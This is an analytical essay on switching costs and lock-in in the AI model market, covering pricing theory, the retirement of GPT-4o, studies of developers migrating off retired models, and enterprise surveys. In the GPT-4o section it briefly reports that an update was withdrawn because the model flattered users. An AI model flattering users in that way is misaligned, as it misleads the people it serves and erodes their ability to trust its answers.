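In a two-year example, the vendor has no reason to hold prices down in the final year. In a market that continues indefinitely, every vendor has a reason to raise prices, to profit from its current customers, and a reason to lower them, to win new ones. Economists call these motives harvesting and investing. In *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (2006), a draft of their 2009 article, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi asked which motive is stronger at realistic switching costs.

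The researchers used the recorded purchases of several hundred American households that bought refrigerated orange juice or margarine between 1993 and 1995. Nobody can observe the cost of changing brands directly, so they inferred it from what happened after sales. If a household switched brands for a temporary discount and stayed with the new brand when the price went back up, this suggested a cost of changing again. After allowing for differences in taste, they estimated switching costs at 15% to 60% of the purchase price. They then simulated competition between the brands and found that prices were lower with switching costs than without, even when they made the switching costs several times larger.

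*Switching Costs and Equilibrium Prices* (Cabral, 2012) explained the result with a more general model of two vendors that can charge their own customers and their rival's customers different prices. The table applies Cabral's formulas to a case where each vendor would earn a margin of 50 per sale if switching were free. Switching costs 30, but 40% of buyers still switch each period because their tastes change.

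| Weight vendors give next period's profit | Margin on own customer | Margin on rival's customer | Average margin | Average margin plus switching expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any weight, with free switching | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| None | 60 | 40 | 52 | 64 |
| Half | 50 | 30 | 42 | 54 |
| 90% | 42 | 22 | 34 | 46 |

A vendor charges its own customers more because they are reluctant to leave, and its rival charges them less to tempt them away. These two changes nearly cancel out. But switching costs also make each customer more valuable to win, so both vendors cut their prices. Patient vendors cut them so far that buyers spend less in total, even after paying to switch. When vendors give the future half as much weight as the present, prices still fall and the vendors earn less between them, but buyers spend more in total because they also pay to switch, and that money goes to nobody.

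Large switching costs have the opposite effect, because few customers leave and most pay the incumbent's high price. If vendors give next period's profit a weight of only a fifth, the average margin falls until the switching cost reaches 30, then rises, passing 50 when the switching cost passes 60. Prices can also rise when one vendor has a clearly better product and makes most of the sales. Cabral (2016) concludes in *Dynamic Pricing in Customer Markets with Switching Costs* that switching costs make competitive markets more competitive and uncompetitive markets less so.

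Cabral's 2012 paper also shows why vendors might create switching costs that reduce their own profits. When these costs are small, each vendor gains by making it a little harder for its own customers to leave, whatever its rival does, but both lose if both do it. An AI vendor's efforts to lock buyers in are therefore weak evidence that vendors as a group will profit.

Evidence from other industries favours the older view. Viard (2007), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?*, found that the price of American toll-free telephone services fell after customers could keep their numbers when changing carrier. Shin and Sudhir, in *Commentaries and Rejoinder* (2009), suggest that the grocery and telephone findings can both be right if switching costs were low in the first case and high in the second. The insurer is probably more like the telephone customers, because switching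 would cost it 125% of a year's spending if its AI bill were $200,000 a year.

Leading AI models are similar, which complicates the sceptics' case. Dubé and colleagues found that switching costs lower prices only when products differ. When products are identical, competition already holds prices at cost, so switching costs can only raise them. But the increase may be small. For example, with a switching cost of 30 and vendors that value next year's profit at 90% of this year's, the incumbent can charge about 3 a year above cost. If it charged more, a rival could pay the customer's switching cost and earn the money back later.

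### Open-weight rivals

The sceptics can also point to models with downloadable weights, which any hosting company can run. A customer using such a model can change hosts without rewriting a prompt or repeating a test, and competition between hosts keeps the price close to the cost of renting the chips. The customer may still be tied to the model, as typists were to QWERTY, but no single company can charge for that dependence.

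Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, gives figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many vendors' models. In mid-2025, closed models, whose weights the vendor keeps private, handled about 80% of the traffic. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models that reached about 90% of their performance. Taboga attributes the premium to reliability, integration and buyers' wish to avoid migration. But switching models on OpenRouter takes little technical work, so some of these buyers were probably paying for better performance.

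Between January and July 2026, the share of OpenRouter traffic going to closed models from the four leading US laboratories fell from 62% to 23%. Traffic to those models still almost tripled, which suggests that open models gained mainly by winning new work. But some established customers did leave. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, saving several million dollars.

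Taboga expects open-weight models to move profits around the industry without eliminating them. A bank or hospital often needs guarantees about data handling and a supplier it can hold liable, and a downloaded model provides neither. Vendors that supply these guarantees, or that already have a large customer base, can keep charging even when a free model performs as well as their own.

### When AI agents do the migrating

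Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI will eliminate much of the cost of switching. In their view, lock-in to systems such as payroll software and customer databases comes mostly from the tedious work of leaving: copying records, changing settings, updating payments and maintaining compliance. These tasks have clear tests of success, such as whether the data arrived, so an AI agent could translate the records, test the connections and run both systems in parallel until the new one was stable. They expect the cost of this work to approach zero as agents become cheaper. Agents could also make it easier to use several competing services at once.

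The insurer's $250,000 might break down as follows. All the figures are invented.

| Part of the move | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting prompts and connections | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Repeating the tests | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Obtaining a new compliance approval | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Staff learning which answers to check | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | $250,000 | $130,000 |

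Switching now costs less than the $180,000 it would save, so the insurer should switch unless its vendor cuts the bill by at least $50,000 over the three years. Previously, the vendor could have raised the bill by nearly $70,000 before switching was worthwhile. The insurer may never need to switch, because a credible threat is enough to get the lower price.

The argument works better for databases than for models. An agent can confirm that every customer record has arrived, but no similar check will show that a new model judges unusual claims as well as the old one did. This distinction is central to the rest of Catalini and colleagues' paper, where the cost of doing work falls quickly while the cost of verifying it depends on scarce human time. They also warn against using AI to check AI, because similar models may share blind spots. By their reasoning, testing and approval costs should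 fall more slowly than the cost of rewriting prompts. They expect approved systems in finance and healthcare to remain especially hard to displace.

They grant two further exceptions. The first is context that a customer cannot export, such as a history of interactions the vendor has used to improve its model. The insurer can copy its prompts and its two thousand graded answers, but perhaps not what a vendor's agent has learned from a year of working with its staff. If vendors do sell such agents to escape thin profits, as *Up the Stack* predicts, this exception could grow just as ordinary migration becomes easy. The second is coordination. If the insurer's repair firms all send their estimates through one vendor's system, an agent can move the insurer to another vendor but cannot make the repair firms switch too.

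Vendors can also try to keep outside agents away from their systems. Catalini and colleagues expect platforms to do this through access limits and terms of service, although an agent that clicks and scrolls like a person is hard to detect. Much will depend on whether the law treats an agent as the user or as automated traffic. A user's right to take their data elsewhere would also cover an agent treated as the user, but a platform can refuse automated traffic.

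Where agents make it easy to leave a vendor, buyers who have already signed gain the most. A buyer who paid 20 in year one, when everyone expected a price of 80 in year two, could now insist on paying 50 instead. The buyer would pay 70 in total, and the vendor would lose 30. Later buyers would pay 50 in both years, because vendors would no longer have a reason to sell the first year at a loss.

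## The case that stability serves users and the public

When a vendor charges a locked-in buyer 80 for a service that a rival sells for 50, the vendor gains the 30 that the buyer loses, and competition may return it to the buyer. But if a vendor retires the insurer's model and the claims staff spend three months regrading test answers, nobody gains the time they lose. People who defend defaults that are hard to change start from this second kind of loss, and add that whoever orders a change often bears little of it.

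The insurer could make this mistake itself. With AI agents doing part of the work, switching cost it $130,000 and saved $180,000, a gain of $50,000. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the new model rejects valid claims for some months, costing claimants $1.5 million. The expected harm to claimants is $75,000, which is more than the insurer gains. But if the rejected claimants rarely complain, the insurer sees only its own gain and switches anyway.

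### Moving too late and moving too soon

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether firms that benefit from sharing a standard can get stuck with an old one. Suppose two firms each gain 5 if both move to a new standard, and a firm that moves alone loses 5. If each knows what the other wants, one moves first, expecting the other to follow. If each sees only a 40% chance of being followed, moving first is worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5, or −1, so both wait even though both want the change. Farrell and Saloner called this "excess inertia". They found that communication eliminates it when the firms want the same thing, but can make it worse when they don't.

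That result favours change, but Farrell and Saloner's *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) describes the opposite danger, that a market can change too soon. When users can move only gradually, the first to adopt a new standard suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else, which again holds change back. But if newcomers choose the new standard, they strand the people who have already invested in the old one. Newcomers have no reason to consider that loss, which can lead to what Farrell and Saloner called "excess momentum".

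Suppose 60 repair firms already send their estimates through an old system, and 40 new firms are about to choose between it and a better new one. Over the system's life, each firm gets $100 of value for every firm using the same system, including itself. The new system is worth an extra $7,000 to each firm that uses it. Converting would cost an established firm $20,000, which is more than the $17,000 it would get from the new system even if all 100 firms used it, so the established firms stay where they are.

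| | Newcomers join the old system | Newcomers join the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 40 newcomers gets | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Each of the 60 established firms gets | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| All 100 firms together get | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |

The newcomers gain $1,000 each by choosing the new system, and the established firms lose $4,000 each. With these numbers, newcomers will choose the new system whenever it is more than $6,000 better, but newcomers and established firms as a whole gain only if the new system is more than $12,000 better. The established firms would lose nothing if the two systems could exchange estimates. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms probably choose incompatibility too often.

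Much AI use lacks this kind of network. A person who drafts letters with a chatbot loses nothing when a stranger picks a different model. But a vendor can still strand users, because it has less reason to keep an old model running once most people have stopped using it.

### When the vendor sets the pace

A vendor can profit from keeping customers on their current version, but also from moving them to a new one. *The neo-Luddite's lament* (Ellison and Fudenberg, 2000) studies a software company with no competitors whose new version can open old files, but whose old version cannot open new ones. Complaints about "forced upgrades" to office software prompted the work.

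In one example that fits their model, a program has 80 existing users, and 20 more people are about to buy it. A new version would be worth $5 more to each user, but relearning it would take each existing user $10 worth of effort. The upgrade would create $500 of value and require $800 worth of effort. The company releases it anyway, because the newcomers have nothing to relearn and will pay $5 more. If being able to open another user's files is worth 30 cents, an existing user who keeps the old version loses $6 by being unable to open the 20 newcomers' files. Upgrading is then worth $11 to each existing user, so they accept the $10 worth of effort and will also pay up to $1 for the new version.

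The company earns an extra $180 from the release, $100 from newcomers and $80 from existing users. But each existing user ends up $6 worse off than without the upgrade. If they had all expected this, together they would have paid $480 less for the original program, leaving the company $300 worse off than if it had been able to promise not to upgrade. If they did not expect it, the company keeps its $180 and they lose the $480. A believable promise not to upgrade can be worth money to both sides, much like a promise about future prices.

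### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, GPT-5 replaced it, and most users lost access to the older model. People protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers only, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

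*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts from the protest over the loss of GPT-4o, written from 6 to 14 August. About 13% described depending on the model for work, such as through prompts and routines built around its habits. About 27% described attachment to it. One user had named a companion Rui and wrote that "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", so moving the same conversations to another model would not have helped. Rights or consent came up in 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing the choice of model, compared with 14.9% of the others. The share reached 52% among posts that used words like "forced", but there were only 31 of these.

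Wu (2026) followed the protest until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship and 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. Of those that made a demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, 42% wanted access, 12% wanted a fairer transition and only 1% wanted compensation or similar redress. Wu used an AI model to sort the posts and compared its sorting of the reasons with a human reader's on a sample of 200, finding moderate agreement. The sorting of demands has not yet been checked this way, so those percentages are provisional.

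OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said that newer models now offered more control over tone and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure makes the group look smaller than it was. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out that only paying subscribers could choose a model. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. For every 100 million users, 0.1% is 100,000 people.

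OpenAI used feedback about GPT-4o to shape its replacement, GPT-5.1, but retired that model from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Companies and universities, however, can turn some older models back on for a limited period while they adapt their work, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

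Both studies show a real loss for the people who posted, but neither can show how common it was. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's from 6,270 accounts that posted about ten times each. It is also unclear whether keeping GPT-4o was good for everyone attached to it. OpenAI had to undo an update to the model in April 2025 because it flattered users, and later counted less emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. The warmth people missed may be hard to separate from the flattery.

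A business with a clear test of quality can benefit from a forced model change. Verint, which sells customer-service software, had to replace the model behind a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main replacement was cheaper and faster, and answered correctly about 10 percentage points more often on one set of questions and 6 points more often on another. The samples were small, but even the cautious estimates showed an improvement. Verint could tell that the answers had improved because people can check whether an answer about a product is correct, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a new model is still Rui.

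### TSB's move to a new computer system

TSB, a British bank, separated from Lloyds in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer system under a contract that allowed it to stay until 2024. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) describes the old system as stable and resilient. TSB nevertheless expected to save money by leaving and wanted more control over changes. The Spanish bank Sabadell, which made a takeover bid in 2015, wanted TSB to move to a version of Sabadell's system by the end of 2017.

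The planners worked backwards from a target date that TSB later acknowledged it had chosen on very little information. When the move slipped, the bank announced a new target of early 2018 before it had finished the new plan, then departed from its own testing principles to stay on schedule. The new system was to run on two data centres at once, but TSB's IT managers agreed to test its performance under load on only one. They didn't regard this as a risk, so they never raised it with the committee responsible. The final test report arrived on the afternoon before the board met to approve the move.

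Over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, TSB moved most of its data in a single step that it could not reverse. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did branch technology. Faults in how the two data centres worked together cut off customers trying to use their accounts online. The failures affected all 550 branches and a significant proportion of the bank's 5.2 million customers.

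Normal service did not return until December 2018, according to the Bank of England. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, an average of about £6 across all its customers. Regulators fined it £48.65 million, reduced from £69.5 million because it settled. The Prudential Regulation Authority also fined the former chief information officer £81,620, according to its *Final Notice* (2023). Redress and fines transfer money from the bank to others, but the hours customers spent trying to reach their accounts benefited no one.

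Regulators penalised TSB for how it moved customers to a new system, but its decision to move was reasonable. The Lloyds contract would have run out in 2024, so the bank had to leave eventually. Staying for another year or two would have given it time to finish testing, and moving customers in several smaller stages would have exposed fewer of them to the faults at once. The case is better evidence for slow, reversible change than for keeping an old system indefinitely.

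### Why medicine wants tested versions

Medical regulators act before a failure like TSB's happens. A trial of software that checks brain scans for strokes is evidence about the version that doctors tested. If the developer retrains the model, the new version may do better on average but worse on scans from one brand of scanner, and the old trial cannot show this.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires the manufacturer of a cleared device to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For AI, that could mean a new application for every important update. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes changes in advance, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make them without applying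 again. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe each change, explain how they will develop and test it, and assess its benefits and risks.

The maker of the stroke software might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it still finds at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. Under that plan, the maker could not release a version that finds 88%. Using the software to look for tumours would be a new purpose and would need a new application.

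Testing delays good updates as well as bad ones. Suppose an update is 90% likely to catch ten more strokes a month, and 10% likely to contain a fault that causes fifty missed strokes a month until hospitals notice it after six months. A three-month test that reliably finds the fault gives up an average of 27 extra detections (0.9 × 10 × 3) and prevents an average of 30 missed strokes (0.1 × 50 × 6), so it is narrowly worth doing. If hospitals noticed the fault after five months, the test would prevent an average of only 25 missed strokes and would not be worth doing.

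A maker that rents its model from an AI vendor can keep using a tested version only while the vendor keeps it running, so how much notice the vendor gives before retiring it matters to patients as well as to the maker.

### Choice and the common default

The GPT-4o protesters wanted to keep using the old model themselves, a much narrower demand than a default that never changes. Wu names nine kinds of demand, and none is that other users should go back to the old model. "We don't need one model to rule them all", wrote one user in Lai's collection. OpenAI could keep GPT-4o available and still give everyone else GPT-5, as it did for six months. The protest therefore supports letting people keep what they rely on, but gives little support to a vendor or regulator who wants to hold everyone to one default.

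Keeping an old model available costs money, and the cost per user rises as others leave. If running one costs $10 million a year, each user would have to pay about $8 a month if there were 100,000 users, and about $83 if there were 10,000. The last users are then stranded much like the repair firms, even though they never needed to exchange files with anyone. OpenAI said its reason for the retirement was to concentrate on the models most people use.

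Selecting a model also does not guarantee that it will answer every message. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, regardless of which one the user had selected. About 21% of the posts with demands in Wu's collection objected to this or to other changes in the model's behavior. OpenAI presented the switching as a safety measure, which suggests a reason to limit choice. Someone who keeps an old model also keeps its protections, and if those are weak, other people may be harmed.

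Some defaults leave no room for individual choice. TSB could not have run two banking systems indefinitely to let each customer choose, and a patient in an emergency ward does not choose the software that reads their scan. One decision binds everyone, including people who had no part in it and cannot easily leave. Disruption does the most damage in these cases, but they are also where an incumbent gains most by exaggerating that damage.

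## How much it costs to replace an AI model

The three views of who gains differ first on how much it costs to replace a model. If the cost were low, vendors would have little to exploit and users little to fear. The insurer's $250,000 was invented, and real figures are scarce because companies seldom publish what they spend on replacing models. But programmers who share their code leave a public record of some of the work involved.

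### What programmers changed when a model retired

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing website GitHub for changes that moved an application off a model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was retiring. The search returned 22,555 changes made between 2024 and September 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement, and in 3,933 of those cases the vendor had already shut the model down. Two researchers independently read a sample of 300 and agreed that only 62% were real moves away from a retired model. The others updated lists and documentation, moved to the model, or only mentioned it. These false matches were more common among the early changes, so Kim reweighted the results to allow for them.

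After this correction, 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date, when requests to the old model should already have been failing. But only 40% of the real late moves in the sample repaired a product that had stopped working. Another 45% looked like planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% tidied up lists of models. Roughly a third of all moves were therefore repairs made after the shutdown. Some failures were hard to notice, such as a program for identifying breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

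People may have moved late because switching took so much work that they kept putting it off, or because it took so little that they saw no need to plan. For most applications, the amount of code involved suggests the second explanation. The table gives medians for the changes whose files Kim could examine.

| Type of application | Share of moves | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a prompt and uses the answer | 78% | 2 | 6 |
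| Lets the model use tools or act as an agent | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Searches documents before answering | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 |

Fine-tuned applications need the most work because the buyer has to repeat the retired model's extra training on the new one. However, the figure of 693 lines comes from just 62 changes. Among the changes the two researchers had confirmed as real, the medians for the three more complex types ranged from 224 to 411 lines. AI already does some of this work, since 43% of the matched changes list an AI coding assistant as a co-author. That fits Catalini and colleagues' forecast that the cost of rewriting will fall first.

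Experience shortened delays but didn't make them less common. Among 85 projects that went through more than one model retirement, the median delay fell from 45 days the first time to 22 afterwards, but the share of moves that were late stayed at 73%.

### How much notice vendors gave

Applications moved earlier when vendors gave longer notice. Kim's estimates imply that doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late move by a little over 60%. For example, if 90% of applications moved late with two months' notice, just under 80% would do so with four. Individual retirements follow this pattern less closely.

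| Retired model or service | Notice in days | Moves after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 Vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o Realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| OpenAI Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

Much of the pattern depends on the last row, which covers the Assistants API, a service for building assistants. Leaving it meant rewriting part of the application, which may itself have encouraged people to plan. OpenAI also shut it down on 26 August 2026, only about a month before Kim stopped collecting data. Across all the retirements, only 27% of late moves came within a month of shutdown. If the same holds here, the share of late moves will eventually be closer to 40%. That would still be well below the figures for two months' notice, but the benefit of a full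 year's notice would look smaller.

How firm a shutdown date is may matter, as well as how far away it is. Google published an "earliest" shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash when it released the model, and in March 2026 it postponed the shutdown from 31 March to 1 June. From February to July, programmers made a steady 23 to 29 changes a week to move off the model, with no rush before or after the deadline. But in the week after each of three Anthropic shutdowns with about two months' notice, the number of fixes jumped to 25 times its earlier level. Kim could not tell whether Google had shut its model down gradually or whether fewer of these projects depended on it.

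### Why so few changed vendor

Of the 2,236 changes that named the new model, only 8% switched to a different vendor. Another 16% added a second vendor, and around 70% stayed with the vendor that had retired the old model. Applications that had broken were no more likely to switch vendors than the others.

This is puzzling if replacing a model takes six lines of code, because buyers should then be able to leave whenever a rival offers something better or cheaper. A retirement should be an especially good time to leave, because they have to pay for a move anyway. Before the retirement, the insurer was right to stay, because moving to the rival would have cost $250,000 and saved only $180,000. Suppose that moving to its vendor's next model would now cost $110,000, mostly for repeating its tests. The insurer would then be right to leave, because moving to the rival would cost only $140,000 more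 than staying and would still save $180,000.

Part of the answer is that six lines is usually how much code changes when an application stays with the same vendor. Most of these applications moved to their vendor's next model, which accepts nearly the same requests. Kim's line counts therefore mostly measure the work of updating to that model, and are a poor guide to the work of switching vendors.

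Most of the insurer's $250,000 also goes on testing, approval and staff learning, which would never appear in the code. Only 4.5% of the matched changes mentioned a set of tests, so many programmers probably didn't check carefully whether the new model's answers were worse. That risk is acceptable for a hobbyist's small project but not for an insurer.

People may have liked the vendor's models and never considered leaving, in which case the cost of switching made no difference.

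Public code is also a skewed sample because it leaves out the private systems of banks and insurers, where approval and testing cost most. Kim's search also missed abandoned projects and changes whose descriptions did not name the old model. Popular projects were just as late as obscure ones, but GitHub measures popularity by how many people have starred a project, which is a poor guide to whether a business depends on it.

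### Two companies that had to test

Two company accounts describe work that does not appear in public code. Tursio sells software that lets employees query company databases in ordinary language. It built the product on OpenAI's GPT-4-32k in 2023. OpenAI later gave a year's notice that it would retire that model, so Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview. OpenAI soon gave three months' notice for that model too, and Tursio moved again, to GPT-4.1.

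*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema et al., 2025) reports that the company's old prompts passed 98% of its tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The failures came from small differences in how the models interpreted a question. Both newer models, for instance, could mistake a database column called TIMES_LATE for a date or time. GPT-4.1 also inferred less than its predecessor and needed more explicit instructions, so prompts that had been a few lines long grew to a page. With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

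Tursio's software makes an average of 33 model calls to answer one question. If each call had even a 2% chance of failing, independent of the others, about half of all questions would involve at least one error.

The first migration took a couple of months. Tursio then put together 110 test questions based on its customers' past use, ranging from simple requests to ones that leave part of the question unstated. Its engineers now run these on each new model, rewrite the prompts that fail and repeat until everything passes, which takes a couple of weeks. Tursio could run the same questions on a rival vendor's model, so preparing for OpenAI to retire its models probably also made it easier to leave OpenAI.

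Verint, the customer-service software company whose forced model change led to better answers, had less trouble with its prompt. Casey and colleagues rewrote the prompt several ways for one of the new models, and no rewrite was clearly better than the version written for the old model. Verint also changed vendors, replacing Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku with a model from Amazon and one from Alibaba.

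Most of the work went into choosing the replacement. Eleven models passed an internal review of bias, privacy, licensing, cost and availability in the regions where Verint has customers. The team then eliminated two that could not reliably produce answers in the required format. Three assessors graded 146 answers to check how reliable an automatic grader was, and the team used that grader to compare the remaining models.

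Even the assessors found some answers hard to judge. In one case, a user with a retired husband asked whether a cap on welfare benefits affected them, and the model said no. One assessor marked the answer correct, another incorrect and the third irrelevant. The first had misread the source document. Verint has more than a dozen products that use language models and has had to replace retiring models roughly once a year.

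Both accounts suggest that testing costs more than rewriting, and Tursio's suggests that testing gets cheaper with practice. But companies that publish their methods are probably better at replacing models than most, and people can usually mark both products' answers right or wrong. The insurer would find it harder to write 110 good test questions about whether a claim deserves sympathy.

### Using several models at once

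Many buyers use several vendors, which would be surprising if leaving a vendor were expensive. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examines three months of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where changing models takes little technical work. In each of four popular applications, two for coding and two for chat, people used models from different vendors. These figures cover each application as a whole, so they cannot show whether one person uses several models or different people each have a favourite.

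New models also took fewer customers from rivals than this mixing might suggest. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while use of competing models from OpenAI and DeepSeek did not visibly change. Two new Google models became popular within weeks, also without an obvious drop in use of other vendors' models. As in Kim's data, people who replaced a model often chose the same vendor's next one, but here no retirement forced them to switch.

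*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of the same marketplace, covered more than 100 trillion tokens. It found that most people who tried a model soon stopped using it, but that some of the earliest users stayed. About 40% of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active in the fifth month, a much higher share than among those who started later. The paper calls this the "glass slipper" effect. According to the paper, these users find that a new model is the first to solve a particular problem, build their systems around it, and then have little reason to try another.

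That would be the kind of lock-in the insurer faces, but the numbers have other explanations. People who adopt a model in its first month may be heavier users who would have stayed longer anyway. Even in these groups, 60% had left by the fifth month. The study also tracks each model separately, so a customer who moved from Claude 4 Sonnet to its successor would count as a loss even though Anthropic had kept the customer.

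Aubakirova and colleagues found that a model priced 10% lower was used only about 0.5% to 0.7% more. Switching costs could explain this weak link between price and use, but so could differences in quality, since expensive models are often better. A fairer test would compare one model's use before and after its price changed.

OpenRouter's customers are unusual. Fradkin notes that much of the traffic comes from programming and role-play, and that it excludes people who use ChatGPT directly. People also join OpenRouter partly because they want to change models easily. The larger study's authors have a stake in its findings because they work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

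*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people who use chatbots directly, collecting 388 responses in late 2025. Of the 170 people who gave complete answers about which assistants they used, 82% used at least two, and the average was nearly three. Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible.

Adding a second assistant is easier than giving up the first. When a survey asked 69 paying ChatGPT users how they would respond to a 25% price rise, 44% said they would keep their plan and 20% said they would move to a competitor. The rest said they would downgrade or stop using AI tools. The respondents came mostly from technology groups on Reddit and from professional networks, and about 80% used an assistant daily or almost daily. Casual users have probably tried fewer alternatives.

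### What executives report

*Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core* (Flanigan, 2026) presents Zapier's survey of 542 executives and other decision-makers at US organisations that pay for AI. Zapier sells software that connects applications with AI models, and promotes it as a way to change models without rebuilding everything around them. Of the respondents, 89% thought they could change vendors within four weeks, and 13% thought they could do it in a day. Two-thirds had already tried to move between AI platforms, and 58% of those said the move had failed or taken significantly more effort than they expected.

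Many of the respondents who expected a quick migration seem to have already had trouble with one, though Zapier presents the results as a gap between confidence and reality. About 38% of the whole sample had trouble, while only 11% thought a move would take longer than four weeks, so at least 27% must have had a difficult or failed migration and still expected to manage one within four weeks. They may have learned from the first attempt, as Tursio did. Or their move may have taken three weeks instead of a planned three days, a delay that would not give a vendor much power over the price. The survey result combines such cases with outright failures.

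IBM's results are more pessimistic. IBM's *Limited Control and Rising Dependencies Leave Enterprises Exposed* (2026) reports that 71% of 1,000 senior executives surveyed in 16 countries would consider it difficult to switch their main AI vendor or model. IBM ran the survey with the research firm Oxford Economics between February and April 2026. The full report, IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty*, adds that 75% of those who had switched or tried to in the previous two years found it difficult. They mentioned moving data, retesting models, meeting compliance rules and technical ties to the old vendor, much the same list as the insurer's.

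IBM also has a commercial interest. It sells cloud computing and consulting, and its report promotes a software platform, developed with the chipmaker AMD, that is meant to give companies more control over their AI systems. The report's most striking result is that 72% of executives would accept a 20% cost increase to keep several vendors. For the insurer, which spends $200,000 a year on AI, that would be an extra $40,000 a year. Executives who accept the increase in a survey might decide differently if they had to pay it.

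The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. A switch can be difficult and still take less than a month, and an executive might call it difficult whether it costs $20,000 or $2 million.

Using several vendors is weak evidence of easy switching, and IBM's report also helps explain why. 73% of the companies described their use of several vendors as intentional, but the leading reason for it was that different parts of the company had made their own choices, and reducing risk came last. If the insurer's claims department uses one vendor and its marketing department uses another, the company is multihoming, but neither department can leave its vendor any more easily.

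### Measuring the cost directly

A better study would follow several hundred companies from before their vendor announces it is retiring a model until after they have moved to another. Each company would record what it spends on rewriting, testing, approval and retraining staff, how long the move takes and whether the answers get worse. Some companies would stay with their vendor and others would leave, so researchers could estimate the extra cost of leaving, which was $140,000 in the insurer's case. The researchers would have to compare companies with similar systems, since those that leave may be the ones that can do so most easily.

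Retirements are useful for this because buyers do not choose when they happen. Researchers could compare companies whose model is about to be retired with similar companies whose model is not. If buyers stay to avoid rewriting and testing, many more should change vendor at a retirement, when they have to do much of this work anyway. If the number hardly rises, either the extra cost of changing vendor is still too high or buyers are content with the one they have. Researchers could use the spending records to help tell which. Kim's 8% has no such comparison, because nobody knows how many of the same applications would have changed vendor in an ordinary month.

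In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that customers in late 2025 were still using older open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, after newer versions had come out. This could be inertia, or the older versions could still be the best choice for some tasks. Li and colleagues note that a stronger claim about inertia would require following groups of users over time to see when they move to a new version.

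To find out whether vendors profit from switching costs, researchers would also need the prices companies pay when they renew their contracts. If switching costs give vendors power, companies with higher switching costs should pay more for the same service at renewal. Researchers would have to subtract any discount those companies received when they first signed from the extra amount they pay, since vendors may have given up part of the gain to compete for the contract. Vendors have the price and usage records, but buyers would have to supply the figures for testing and staff time.

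## Whether people keep a default because they prefer it

Most of the programmers who had to replace a retired model stayed with the same vendor, and they may have done so because they liked its models. If so, the vendor earned its profit with a good product, but if they stayed for other reasons, some of the profit came from being the default.

The number of people who keep a default does not show how many prefer it. Suppose a phone comes with one AI assistant, and a year later 90 of 100 owners still use it. All 100 may have compared it with a rival, and 90 preferred it. Or 80 may never have thought about it, and the other 20 split evenly between the two. In the second case, the assistant is no more popular than its rival among people who made a choice.

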